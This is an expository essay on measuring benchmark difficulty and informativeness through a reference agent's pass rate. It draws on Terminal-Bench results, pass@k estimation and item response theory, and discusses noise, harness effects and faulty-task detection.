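# Pass rate against a fixed agent as a measure of how hard and how informative a task set is

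## What the pass rate of a fixed agent measures

The pass rate of an AI agent on a set of tasks is the share of its attempts that an automatic check accepts. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it act on a computer and the limits on how long it may run. Researchers use task sets as benchmarks for comparing agents and as training sets for models. In both cases, the people who build a set usually want to tell others how hard it is. They often do this by running one agent, called the reference agent, on every task and publishing its pass rate.

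Harbor's *openthoughts-tblite* page lists OpenThoughts-TBLite, for example, as a "difficulty-calibrated" benchmark of 100 tasks. It labels a task easy if the reference model, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed it at least 70% of the time, medium from 40 to 69%, hard from 10 to 39%, and extreme below 10%.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

Much of the work on this measure concerns terminal tasks, in which the agent operates a Linux machine by typing commands. The standard benchmark for these tasks is Terminal-Bench. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, each with an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a solution by the task's author.

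*Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 5,723 machine-written training tasks and prints much of one attempt step by step. The instruction is to produce a cleaned list of the treatment methods that appear in a video. The environment is an isolated Linux system that holds the video, which shows fifteen seconds of lecture slides on adolescent depression.

The model, DeepSeek-V3.2, cannot operate this machine by itself. It needs a harness, a program that passes commands to the machine and results back to the model. The harness here is Terminus 2, which works with any model. It shows the model the instruction and the current state of the terminal, and the model replies with a short analysis, a plan and a batch of keystrokes. The harness types the keystrokes, waits as long as the model specified, and returns what appears on the screen. This repeats until the model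 marks the task complete or reaches a limit.

The attempt took eleven steps. The model made sure a video tool was available, extracted fifteen still images from the video and wrote a script to read the text in each one. Its first list had five lines, including the title slide, "Introduction to Adolescent Depression". Because the title was not a treatment, the model filtered the list by keywords, which left four lines. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent wrote, the commands it ran and the results it received.

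Then the verifier, the automatic check that decides whether an attempt passes, ran six small tests on the file the agent left. They check that the file exists, that it has at least four lines, and that it mentions each of four treatments. All six succeeded, so the attempt earned a reward of 1. Judging by their names, none of the tests checks for lines that don't belong, so the five-line draft would probably have passed too. Passing depends only on the verifier's checks, which can require more or less than the instruction does.

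Task writers usually show that a task is solvable by supplying a reference solution, a script that completes it. Harbor's *Task Structure* documents a common format for such tasks, which also fixes the time limit, processors and memory for each one. It describes an "Oracle" agent that only runs the reference solution. If the verifier then returns a 1, at least one solution passes. Cheng and colleagues describe a check that every test fails on the untouched environment, which catches verifiers that accept anything. Neither check can show that the verifier accepts other correct solutions.

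### From attempts to a percentage

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. With one run per task, the pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Setting the model's randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation. Trajectories diverge early, often within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grow into different strategies.

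Careful evaluators therefore run each task several times. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, its pass rate on that task is c/n. The pass rate of the set is the unweighted average of these fractions over all tasks. This average, called pass@1, estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds on a task drawn at random from the set. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard requires five attempts per task, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), for a total of 445 attempts on 89 tasks. If one task goes from never solved to always solved, the pass rate of the set rises by 1.1 percentage points.

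Even five attempts leave a lot of noise, because the 89 tasks are a sample of all the tasks that someone might have written. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* accounted for this when comparing agents in adjacent places on the leaderboard. In 24 of 25 cases, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

A related figure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that is now standard. Make n attempts, with n at least k, and count the c passes. The estimate for the task is

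1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no pass. With five attempts and one pass, pass@3 comes to 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The tempting shortcut of plugging the observed rate of one in five into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 49%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

They also show three programming problems that their model solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If attempts are independent, those probabilities imply the following:

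| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | ~100% |
| Undo a cyclic scrambling of a text | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The same model can look weak or strong on the same problems, depending on how many samples it gets. It solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

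Pass@1 and pass@3 can even rank agents differently. Cheng and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, MiniMax-M2.7 leads GPT-5.2 on pass@1 (56.2% to 53.9%) but trails it on pass@3 (65.2% to 74.2%). An agent gains more from extra attempts when it passes many tasks some of the time than when it passes some tasks always and the rest never. Two task sets on which an agent has the same pass@1 of 50% can differ in this way. If the agent has an independent 50% chance on each attempt at every task, its pass@2 is 75%, but if it always passes half the tasks and never passes the others, its pass@2 is still 50%.

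### A number that belongs to a pair

A pass rate depends on both the task set and the agent, although people often quote it as a fact about the task set alone. The agent has several parts that can change.

The pass rate on a given task set depends most obviously on the model. With the Terminus 2 harness, the leaderboard figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* rise from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 54.0% for GPT-5.2 and 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With a different harness, SageAgent, GPT-5.3-Codex scores 78.4%, a larger gain than the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex. The harness is the most likely cause, because the leaderboard's rules forbid entrants to change time limits or machine resources. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page accordingly reports results for combinations of model and harness, never for a model alone.

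Part of the harness effect comes from time limits. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, kept the OpenAI model fixed but replaced OpenAI's Codex harness with Terminus 2, and accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap. Figures from Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a benchmark of 82 tasks chosen for difficulty, fit this explanation. Six open models solved about as many tasks in Terminus 2 (26) as in the Claude Code harness (28), but took 19 minutes per attempt instead of 11. Under a tight limit, a slow harness fails tasks that it would have finished with more time. Harbor-Index sets most of its limits at 1.2 to 1.5 times the running time of the fastest model, whereas Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task.

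The pass rate also depends on the computing resources available to the agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only those resources. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement of each task's memory and processor allowance. Up to three times the allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the agent succeed with more resource-intensive methods. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, they crash before writing any of the solution, while a model that implements the mathematics from scratch succeeds.

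Hints count too. For half of the walk-through above I would not have guessed it, but the model was working from a ten-step checklist.

Cheng and colleagues give their agent a guideline while they collect training data. On 500 of their tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 39.6% with such a guideline and 27.6% without one.

A fixed agent's pass rate also changes when the tasks change. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, and the pass rate of one unchanged agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, rose by 12.1 points. Version 4.0 introduced a numbering rule that separates changes to the instructions, the environment or the agent's resources, which require everyone to run the agents again, from changes to a verifier, which only require regrading the old attempts.

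Holding the agent fixed removes half of these sources of variation. If an agent passes 40% of one set and 80% of another under the same limits and on the same machines, and the gap exceeds the noise, the first set is harder for that agent. A second agent might still do better on the first set than on the second.

### Two ways to train on a task set

Tasks used to test agents can also be used to train them, and Terminal-Bench (2025) released the Harbor software for both purposes. The model being trained, called the learner, is usually a different model from the reference agent and often much weaker.

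In fine-tuning on trajectories, the learner imitates recorded attempts, usually those of a stronger agent, the teacher. At each step, the learner receives the instruction and everything that has happened so far, and training makes it more likely to produce the teacher's next message. The verifier can filter out failed attempts, though Cheng and colleagues keep them. With filtering, the teacher's pass rate determines how many attempts each example takes. If the teacher tries every task equally often, a successful trajectory takes an average of about 2.5 attempts at a pass rate of 39.6%, and about 3.6 at 27.6%.

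Reinforcement learning from verified outcomes needs no teacher, because the learner attempts each task itself, typically several times, and a verifier scores every attempt. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The pass rate that directly matters is the learner's own, since a task it fails every time gives it no success to reinforce.

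### Why builders use the measure, and what they conclude from it

Running an agent costs little compared with asking people. The 5,723 teacher attempts in *Terminal-World* cost $421, or about seven cents each. For Harbor-Index, six reviewers spent about 66 hours labeling what went wrong in 200 attempts, in two passes at roughly ten minutes per attempt. Agents are not always cheap, though. The evaluation from which Harbor-Index drew its candidates used more than $300,000 of computing. The procedure is also automatic and yields a percentage for any set in a compatible format, so sets by different makers look directly comparable.

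The main alternatives to pass rate need human effort. One is the time a skilled person takes to complete the task, and the other is a difficulty rating by the task's author. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) found that authors' ratings on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a correlation of −0.46 with agents' pass rates. In other task sets, where difficulty labels were set during automatic generation, the correlation was −0.07 to −0.11.

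An agent can fail a task because the task is hard, but also because the time limit is too short, the machine is too small, or the task is defective and its verifier rejects correct work. When builders and readers see a low pass rate, they most naturally conclude that the tasks are hard, without ruling out the other causes. For example, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, calls Terminal-Bench 2.0 "quite challenging" partly because no model scored above 50% on its hard tasks at release.

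A low pass rate also serves as evidence that a benchmark is informative, because agents have room to improve and differences between them can still show. On the 105 tasks that Huang and colleagues built, for example, six models score between 17% and 47%. But seeing that spread required testing all six models. A single agent's score of 17% is equally compatible with a task set on which every other agent also scores 17%.

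The boldest conclusion drawn from a pass rate is that tasks a capable agent often fails will teach a model more. Cheng and colleagues argue this for *Terminal-World*, where the reference agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, has a pass rate near 40%. The pass rate supports this conclusion least directly, because it describes the reference agent rather than the model being trained. Qwen3-8B, the small model that Huang and colleagues trained, passed only 2.6% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 before training. Such a model may never pass a task that DeepSeek-V3.2 passes two times in five. This may not matter if the model learns by copying another agent's successes, but it matters a great deal if the model has to find its own solutions.

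## What test theory says about difficulty and information

Designers of school and employment tests have long used pass rates to choose questions. The theory they built treats a question's difficulty and its usefulness for comparing people as separate properties. Much of it goes back to Frederic Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952). Test theorists call each question an item, which corresponds here to a task, and the test taker corresponds to an agent.

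### Difficulty and discrimination

The older branch of the field, classical test theory, describes each item with two statistics, difficulty and discrimination. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, define difficulty as p, the proportion of test-takers who answer correctly, so a higher difficulty value means an easier item. Discrimination is the correlation between passing the item and the score on the whole test. It is high when people who pass the item tend to do well on the rest of the test.

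Difficulty limits how much an item can separate people. The variance of a result scored 1 or 0 is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. For a fixed number of people, this is proportional to the number of pairs in which one person passed and the other failed. If 70 of 100 people pass an item, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The textbook chapter *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)* sets this as an exercise, alongside an item that 90 people pass, which separates only 900 pairs. An even split separates the most, 2,500, and an item that everyone passes or everyone fails separates none. An item's discrimination describes whether the person who passed in each pair tends to be the stronger one.

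An item's p, the proportion of attempts that pass, and its discrimination, the correlation between passing and ability, both depend on who takes the test. A stronger group raises p, and Hambleton and Jones point out that a more varied group tends to raise the correlation. With a single reference agent, p comes from repeated attempts by the same agent, and discrimination can't be calculated because the correlation requires test-takers who differ in ability. A reference agent's pass rate therefore measures only how difficult the tasks are for that agent.

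### The curve behind a pass rate

Item response theory, which grew out of Lord's work, gives each item a curve instead of a pair of group statistics. The curve shows the probability P that a test-taker of ability θ passes. In the common two-parameter model,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the difficulty, the level of ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With a = 1, an agent one unit below b passes 27% of the time and an agent one unit above it passes 73%. With a = 3, those figures become 5% and 95%. The model is easiest to handle in logits, the logarithm of the odds of passing, because ln(P/(1 − P)) equals a(θ − b).

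The model also shows how much one attempt at a task reveals about an agent's ability. Newsom (2025), in lecture notes on the subject, defines this information as the square of the curve's slope divided by P(1 − P). The slope is the amount by which the pass rate moves when ability changes, and P(1 − P) is the random variation in a single attempt. The slope of the logistic curve is aP(1 − P), so the information is

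I = (aP(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P).

Since P(1 − P) equals ¼ − (P − ½)², information is greatest when the agent passes half the time and falls toward zero as P approaches 0 or 1. With a = 1, information is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.24 at 40%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.01 at 1%. About 25 tasks with a 1% pass rate give as much information as one with a 50% pass rate. Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information.

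P in this formula is the probability that the agent being measured passes the item, not the pass rate of a group. Lord gives the example of a test for awarding one scholarship among 100 candidates. He recommends items that the two best candidates would each get right about half the time, rather than items so hard that only one or two of the group can answer them. The share of the whole group that passes the recommended items depends on how far ahead the top two are. If all the candidates are about equally able, it is nearly half, and if the top two are far ahead, nobody else may pass a single item. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, notes that people often misread the 50% rule by applying it to the group's pass rate, and choose items with a 10% pass rate to select the top 10% of applicants.

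Benchmark builders can make the same mistake. To separate the best current agents, they need tasks that those agents pass about half the time. A low pass rate for a small, cheap reference agent doesn't show that the tasks meet this condition, because the best agents may always pass them.

Guessing moves the peak. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a version of the information formula that allows for a chance c of passing without any ability. If a perfect agent always passes, that formula peaks at P = (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4, which is 50% when c is zero and 68% for a question with four answer options. Lord had earlier worked on this problem in *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests to the Distribution…* (1952), and the University of Washington's *item analysis* page lists the ideal pass rates from that paper:

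| Answer options | Halfway from chance to 100% | Peak of the information | Lord's ideal pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 63% | 68% | 74% |
| 3 | 67% | 73% | 77% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% | 85% |

The last two columns differ because Lord looked at the reliability of scores across a group, whereas the information formula concerns one test-taker. Both are above 50% because results on multiple-choice items become less reliable as the pass rate drops toward chance. Terminal tasks rarely offer an agent anything to guess from, so 50% should be about right for them. But if a lax verifier accepts careless work, weak agents will sometimes pass, and the most informative pass rate will rise as it does with guessing.

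### Two task sets with the same pass rate

Suppose a reference agent has a 40% pass rate on each of two sets of 100 tasks. On set A, it has a 40% chance of passing each task. On set B, it always passes the same 40 tasks and always fails the other 60.

A second agent that is stronger by 0.5 logits on every task would have a pass rate of 52% on set A, because the logit rises from ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 to 0.09. The model can't represent a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so for set B this example treats "always" as 99.9% and "never" as 0.1%. The improvement then adds about 0.02 expected passes across the 40 easy tasks and 0.04 across the 60 hard ones, so the two agents would look tied on set B.

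Even set A measures the gap between the two agents fairly imprecisely. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the first agent's score is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the second agent's is 5.0. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 7 points, so the true gap of 12 points is less than two standard errors. The weaker agent would score higher in about 4% of such comparisons, and the measured gap would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 14 points, less than half the time. Five attempts per task would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 3 points, enough to detect the gap reliably on these particular tasks.

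Set B has far less noise. The reference agent will score 40, or very nearly 40, on every run. A builder could easily mistake this consistency for precision. Lord warned that the standard error of test scores is smallest for the people whom the test separates least, because they are practically certain to get every item wrong or every item right. In one of his examples, very weak test-takers score 0.3 items on average, with a standard error of perhaps 0.2, while people two units of ability above them average 0.31. The small standard error is of no use here because the score barely depends on ability.

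The average pass rate doesn't show this difference between the sets, but the per-task pass rates used to compute it do, so no further runs are needed. The mean of P(1 − P) over the tasks is 0.24 for set A and practically zero for set B.

The formula is also symmetric, so a task with a pass rate of 1% carries as little information as one with a pass rate of 99%. A benchmark on which agents pass nothing (a floor) is therefore as useless for comparing those agents as one on which they pass everything (a ceiling). People readily call a benchmark at the ceiling exhausted, but they tend to describe one at the floor as having plenty of room.

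How informative each set is depends on the agent. An agent 6.9 logits stronger than the reference agent would pass half of the 60 hard tasks in set B and more than 99% of set A, so set B is far more informative for that agent.

A set stops being informative sooner when its curves are steeper. Lord compared hypothetical tests with different spreads of difficulty, and the one made entirely of 50% items separated people best across a range that covered about 99% of them. But those items had shallow curves, on which the chance of success rose from 10% to 90% over about five standard deviations of ability. The curves for language models can be much steeper. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted them to the answers of 114 models released from 2023 to 2026. Across the 32 groups of questions, the median discrimination was 8.3, on a scale where the models'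 abilities have a standard deviation of 1. At that steepness, half a standard deviation is enough to get from 10% to 90% of the way up the curve. If agent tasks behave similarly, a set in which every task suits one agent will give little information about an agent that is moderately better. A benchmark meant to last would need a spread of difficulties, which would leave fewer informative tasks for any one agent.

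### Hard benchmarks that separate models poorly

The two-parameter model does not tie an item's discrimination, a, to its difficulty, b, so a hard item can discriminate well or poorly. Zhou and colleagues estimated both for 41,871 questions in 11 benchmarks, using the answers of 12 language models. TheoremQA, which asks about scientific and mathematical theorems, was the hardest benchmark on average and came tenth in discrimination. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was third hardest and came last in discrimination. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern within MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics had the lowest average discrimination, while high school government and psychology had some of the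 highest. The paper describes these results as relative to the models analyzed, and a stronger group of models might well reverse some of them.

High discrimination doesn't guarantee high information either. In the rankings of Zhou and colleagues, GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, came second in discrimination and last in information, while GPQA Diamond came last in discrimination and first in information. The rankings can differ this much because the discrimination parameter *a* measures the steepness in the middle of the curve, while information depends on the steepness at the agent's ability level. An item that sharply separates weak models from strong ones can therefore give almost no information when all the models being compared are strong.

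They tested this by selecting 1,000 questions in different ways and using each selection to rank only the stronger models. They compared the results with a ranking based on human preferences, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The questions with the most information gave a τ of 0.90, those with the highest discrimination gave 0.38, and all 41,871 questions gave 0.24. The strong models' scores on the highly discriminating questions were almost identical.

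I trust the direction of this result more than its size, because the study had only eight strong models and a few swaps in rank can change τ a lot. Twelve models is also very few for fitting curves of this kind, for which Hambleton and Jones suggest more than 500 test-takers. Zhou and colleagues checked that their estimates were stable, but they varied the questions rather than the models.

A deeper limitation is that the two-parameter model assumes a single ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that this implies a language model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. But one agent may be better at statistics and another at configuring servers, and then the information in a task depends on which ability someone wants to measure. Researchers who fit such curves to coding agents face the same problem.

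### Discrimination as a sign of a defective task

If strong agents fail a task more often than weak ones, the task may be flawed. Test designers have long used this pattern as a warning. Hambleton and Jones list a low or negative discrimination parameter (*a*) among the usual marks of a poor item.

Land and Bikel describe a case that shows how this happens. The question presents two JavaScript programs that are meant to return two numbers, the count of even palindromes and the count of odd ones, and the model has to pick the better program. The benchmark's makers ran tests on the programs and labeled the one that passed as the right answer. But that program has a bug that the tests missed, which makes it return only the second number. A model that reads the code carefully will choose the other program and be marked wrong, while a model that guesses will be marked right half the time.

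To see how well such patterns reveal errors, Land and Bikel ranked about 19,000 questions from most to least suspicious by several methods. They then had GPT-5.4 judge whether the official answer was wrong, given the arguments of models on both sides. Leaving aside questions that were a matter of taste, these are the shares of wrong answers among the most suspicious:

| Most suspicious questions | Wrong among first 100 | Wrong among first 200 |
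|---|---|---|
| Lowest pass rate over all models | 80% | 73.5% |
| Lowest a in the two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |
| Lowest correlation with the rest of the test | 98% | 88% |
| Land and Bikel's own indicator | 98% | 95% |

Their indicator fits two curves to each question, one where an arbitrarily strong model always agrees with the official answer and one where it never does. The question is suspicious if the second curve fits better.

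The first row matters most for anyone who reads a low pass rate as difficulty, because most of the questions with the lowest pass rates on these benchmarks were faulty rather than hard. I wouldn't apply that percentage to terminal tasks. The benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions and comparisons of two or more answers, many of them easy for current models, so faulty questions make up much of the group with the lowest pass rates. A strong model also produced the labels, and it may share the blind spots of the strong models whose disagreement made the questions suspect. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but the whole panel could still share the same mistakes.

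A good question can also have negative discrimination. The indicator flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions, which Land and Bikel had assumed were sound because experts wrote and checked them. On these six, weak models seem to answer almost at random, while stronger models' extra knowledge leads them to the same plausible wrong answer. The models' answers alone can't distinguish this from an error in the answer key, so Land and Bikel recommend using the flags to decide which questions to review.

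Low discrimination is even weaker evidence than negative discrimination that a task is broken, particularly for hard tasks. *CurveShift* (2026) simulated tasks with a true discrimination of 1.0 and recorded each agent as passing a task if it succeeded in at least half its attempts. The estimated discrimination was 0.49. When nearly every recorded result is a failure, success hardly varies with ability and the curve looks flat. Using the actual number of successes raised the estimate to 0.83. A builder who deletes tasks with low discrimination may therefore delete sound, hard tasks along with the broken ones.

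Zhou and colleagues use a different warning sign, feasibility, which is the highest pass rate the fitted curve reaches, however able the model. They found low values for TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond and attributed them to vague or underspecified questions. That may be true of some questions, but feasibility can also be low because a question is beyond the best models in the study. With 12 models, most of them now far from the frontier, it is hard to see how one could distinguish these two causes from the fit.

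All these methods need many agents. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to 15, the share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious questions dropped from 98% to 85%, and with 7 models to 71%. With one reference agent, there is no pattern across abilities to examine.

### Tasks that no agent passes yet

A curve can't be fitted to a task that every agent fails, because the data are equally consistent with any difficulty beyond the best agent's reach. Before fitting, Land and Bikel had to remove 27 questions that every generative model got wrong. They inspected each one by hand and found that none was simply too hard. In 22 cases the official answer was worse than the alternative, and in the other 5 both answers were defensible.

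I don't think we should expect the same of terminal tasks that no agent passes. On a question with two options, a model that guesses is right half the time, so unanimous failure by more than 100 models is far below chance and almost certainly needs an explanation such as a wrong answer key. On an open-ended task, the chance of passing by luck is close to zero, so unanimous failure could mean either that the task is sound but too hard for every agent or that it is broken. Someone has to inspect the task to find out which.

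The hardest tasks carry no information today, but builders have good reason to include them because later agents will be stronger. If the curve has a = 1, a task that today's agent passes 1% of the time will have a pass rate of 7% for an agent that is 2 logits stronger, and 50% for one that is 4.6 logits stronger. Similarly, to measure what a class has learned, Hambleton and Jones advise giving easier items before the course and harder ones after it, so that each test is most precise at the students' likely ability level. Both sets of items measure the same ability on one scale, so the teacher can subtract the first estimate from the second.

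The reply holds only if the tasks are solvable, and a reference solution that passes the verifier is some evidence that they are. It is much harder to know how long the builder will have to wait. Zhou and colleagues use a headroom score for this purpose, which is the slope of the curve at the ability of the best model tested. But the slope is close to zero both for tasks that model almost never passes and for tasks it almost always passes, so the score identifies only tasks that the best model has already begun to pass.

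A task with a pass rate of zero can soon become easy as agents improve. The rate often comes from very few attempts, and an agent with a true pass rate of 45% will still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. If the task's curve is steep, a modest improvement can also take agents from almost never passing to usually passing, however many attempts are made. If a is 8, close to the median that Land and Bikel found, an agent one unit below a task's difficulty will pass it about once in 3,000 attempts, and an agent 1.25 units stronger will pass it 88% of the time. If a is 1 and the first agent passes a task equally rarely, the stronger agent will still pass it only about once in 850 attempts.

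## Whether different agents fail the same tasks

A reference agent's pass rate measures how hard a task set is in general only if other agents find the same tasks hard. Testing this requires task-by-task results from many agents, which the public leaderboards of coding benchmarks now provide. For example, the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, holds results from 175 agent configurations.

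### Agreement on which tasks are harder

Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) define a task's difficulty in *DARE* as the share of agents that failed it, among those that tried it. To test whether this depends on the choice of agents, they split the 125 configurations with results on all 500 tasks into two groups, in four ways. For each split, they ranked the tasks by difficulty within each group and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 again means complete agreement.

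| Basis of the split | Groups | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 12 OpenAI, 9 Anthropic | 0.808 |
| Harness | 41 with mini-SWE-agent, 84 with others | 0.914 |
| Submission date | Earlier half, later half | 0.921 |
| Overall pass rate | Higher half, lower half | 0.894 |

This is the strongest evidence so far for judging relative difficulty by pass rates. Builders often choose a small, cheap model as the reference agent. The last row is the most reassuring for them because it shows that the tasks weaker agents fail most often are largely the ones stronger agents fail most often. Even the lowest figure is high, and Lee and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the small groups. With nine agents, a task's difficulty can take only ten values.

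SWE-bench Verified contains only Python tasks, but similar evidence exists for terminal tasks. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) hid some agents' results and predicted them from each task's average pass rate among the remaining agents. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. The AUC was 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.84 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Because this method makes the same predictions for every hidden agent, it can only do well if agents tend to fail the same tasks.

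### From a mean score to a prediction for each task

Ge and colleagues use an item response model to predict which tasks an agent will pass, which a mean score of 60% can't show. The model gives every task the same discrimination, a = 1, and splits the agent's ability θ into a part for the language model and a part for the harness. The logit of the pass rate is then θ_model + θ_harness − b, where b is the task's difficulty. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and harnesses do, so the split lets Ge and colleagues put four benchmarks on one scale. The average difficulty is −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks, and 2.91 for GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster. An agent with an even chance on an average SWE-bench Pro task would pass an average SWE-bench Verified task 78% of the time and an average GSO task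 8% of the time. These estimates use the results of many agents, while a comparison of pass rates against a fixed agent uses only one. They leave out tasks that no agent solved, which probably makes the hardest benchmarks look somewhat easier than they are.

The statistical model also predicts the results of agents whose language model and harness appear in the data only in other combinations. The AUC for these agents was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Adding the language model's ability to the harness's ability worked almost as well as giving every agent its own ability, with a loss in AUC of at most 0.005.

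That is a fairly weak test of whether the two parts are independent. Every model ran in the same harness on SWE-bench Pro and GSO, and the average model appeared in only three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of the 72 harnesses in the combined data, 46 occur only once, which gives the fit little basis for separating a good harness from a good model in those cases. Ge and colleagues warn that the independence may break down as companies train more models for particular harnesses.

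They also tried to use the instruction, the tests, the reference solution and the state of the software project to predict the difficulty of new tasks without running any agents on them. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for difficulties fitted to the actual results. Much of the lower AUC doesn't come from knowing anything about the tasks, so the predictions are further from the fitted difficulties than these figures suggest.

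Suppose a strong agent passes 80% of its attempts and a weak agent passes 20%, with equally many attempts each. A predictor that rates all tasks as equally hard will always give the strong agent the better chance. A random success comes from the strong agent 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the weak agent 80% of the time, so the predictor ranks the success above the failure in 64% of pairs. In another 32% of pairs, both attempts come from the same agent, and these ties count half. The predictor therefore has an AUC of 0.80 without any information about which tasks are harder.

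Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks to show that AUC can rise even when the predictor can't order two tasks within a benchmark. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806. When they measured the order directly, their best set of features reached a rank correlation of 0.399 with the fitted difficulties, and 0.225 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen.

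Ge and colleagues' task features clearly improved on a baseline that used only each agent's average success and reached 0.66 to 0.73. Lee and colleagues predicted difficulty from 151 task features and got rank correlations of 0.476 to 0.621 on task sets held out from training. But three of their four sets come from the same original benchmark, which makes prediction easier. Builders still have to run agents to find out which of their tasks are hard.

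### One agent compared with many

The high correlations in *DARE* are between averages over groups of agents. A single agent gives a much noisier picture, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Let r be the correlation between two agents' results across tasks, with each result recorded as a pass or a fail. If r is the same for every pair of agents, the difficulties computed from groups of m and n agents have a correlation of

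r√(mn) / √((1 + (m − 1)r)(1 + (n − 1)r)).

A correlation of r = 0.29 between single agents' results would produce the rank correlation of 0.808 between the OpenAI and Anthropic group averages, and r = 0.16 would produce the 0.914 between the two harness groups. One agent's results would then correlate with the average of a very large group at √r, which is 0.54 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats agents as interchangeable and rank correlations as ordinary ones. Group averages can correlate at around 0.9 even when one run of one agent matches the general order of the tasks only moderately well.

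In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks of their corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt passed, the model 2.65% and the harness 0.29%. The task's share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between two agents' results on the same tasks. None of these factors explained the remaining 65%. Each combination of model and harness tried each task only once, so this remainder includes both luck and differences in which tasks each agent is good at.

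Rerunning the same agent can help separate chance variation from real differences between agents. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had expected to take longest. When they reran the same agent, the result changed on a median of 13% of tasks. When they swapped the model and kept the harness, it changed on 26%. Two agents with unrelated results that each pass half the tasks would disagree on 50%, so even on this difficult subset the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in overall ability, since the strongest model passed about 37 of the 45 tasks and the weakest about 12.

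More attempts per task reduce the luck, and so does averaging over a large set. Neither removes the agent's own strengths and weaknesses, which can distort a comparison between task sets. Dan and colleagues marked 51 of their tasks as Hard. Their results imply the following pass rates for four agents:

| Agent's model | Other 591 tasks | 51 Hard tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.0% | 58.8% | 39 |
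| Inkling | 92.7% | 56.9% | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.5% | 90.2% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 88.2% | 5 |

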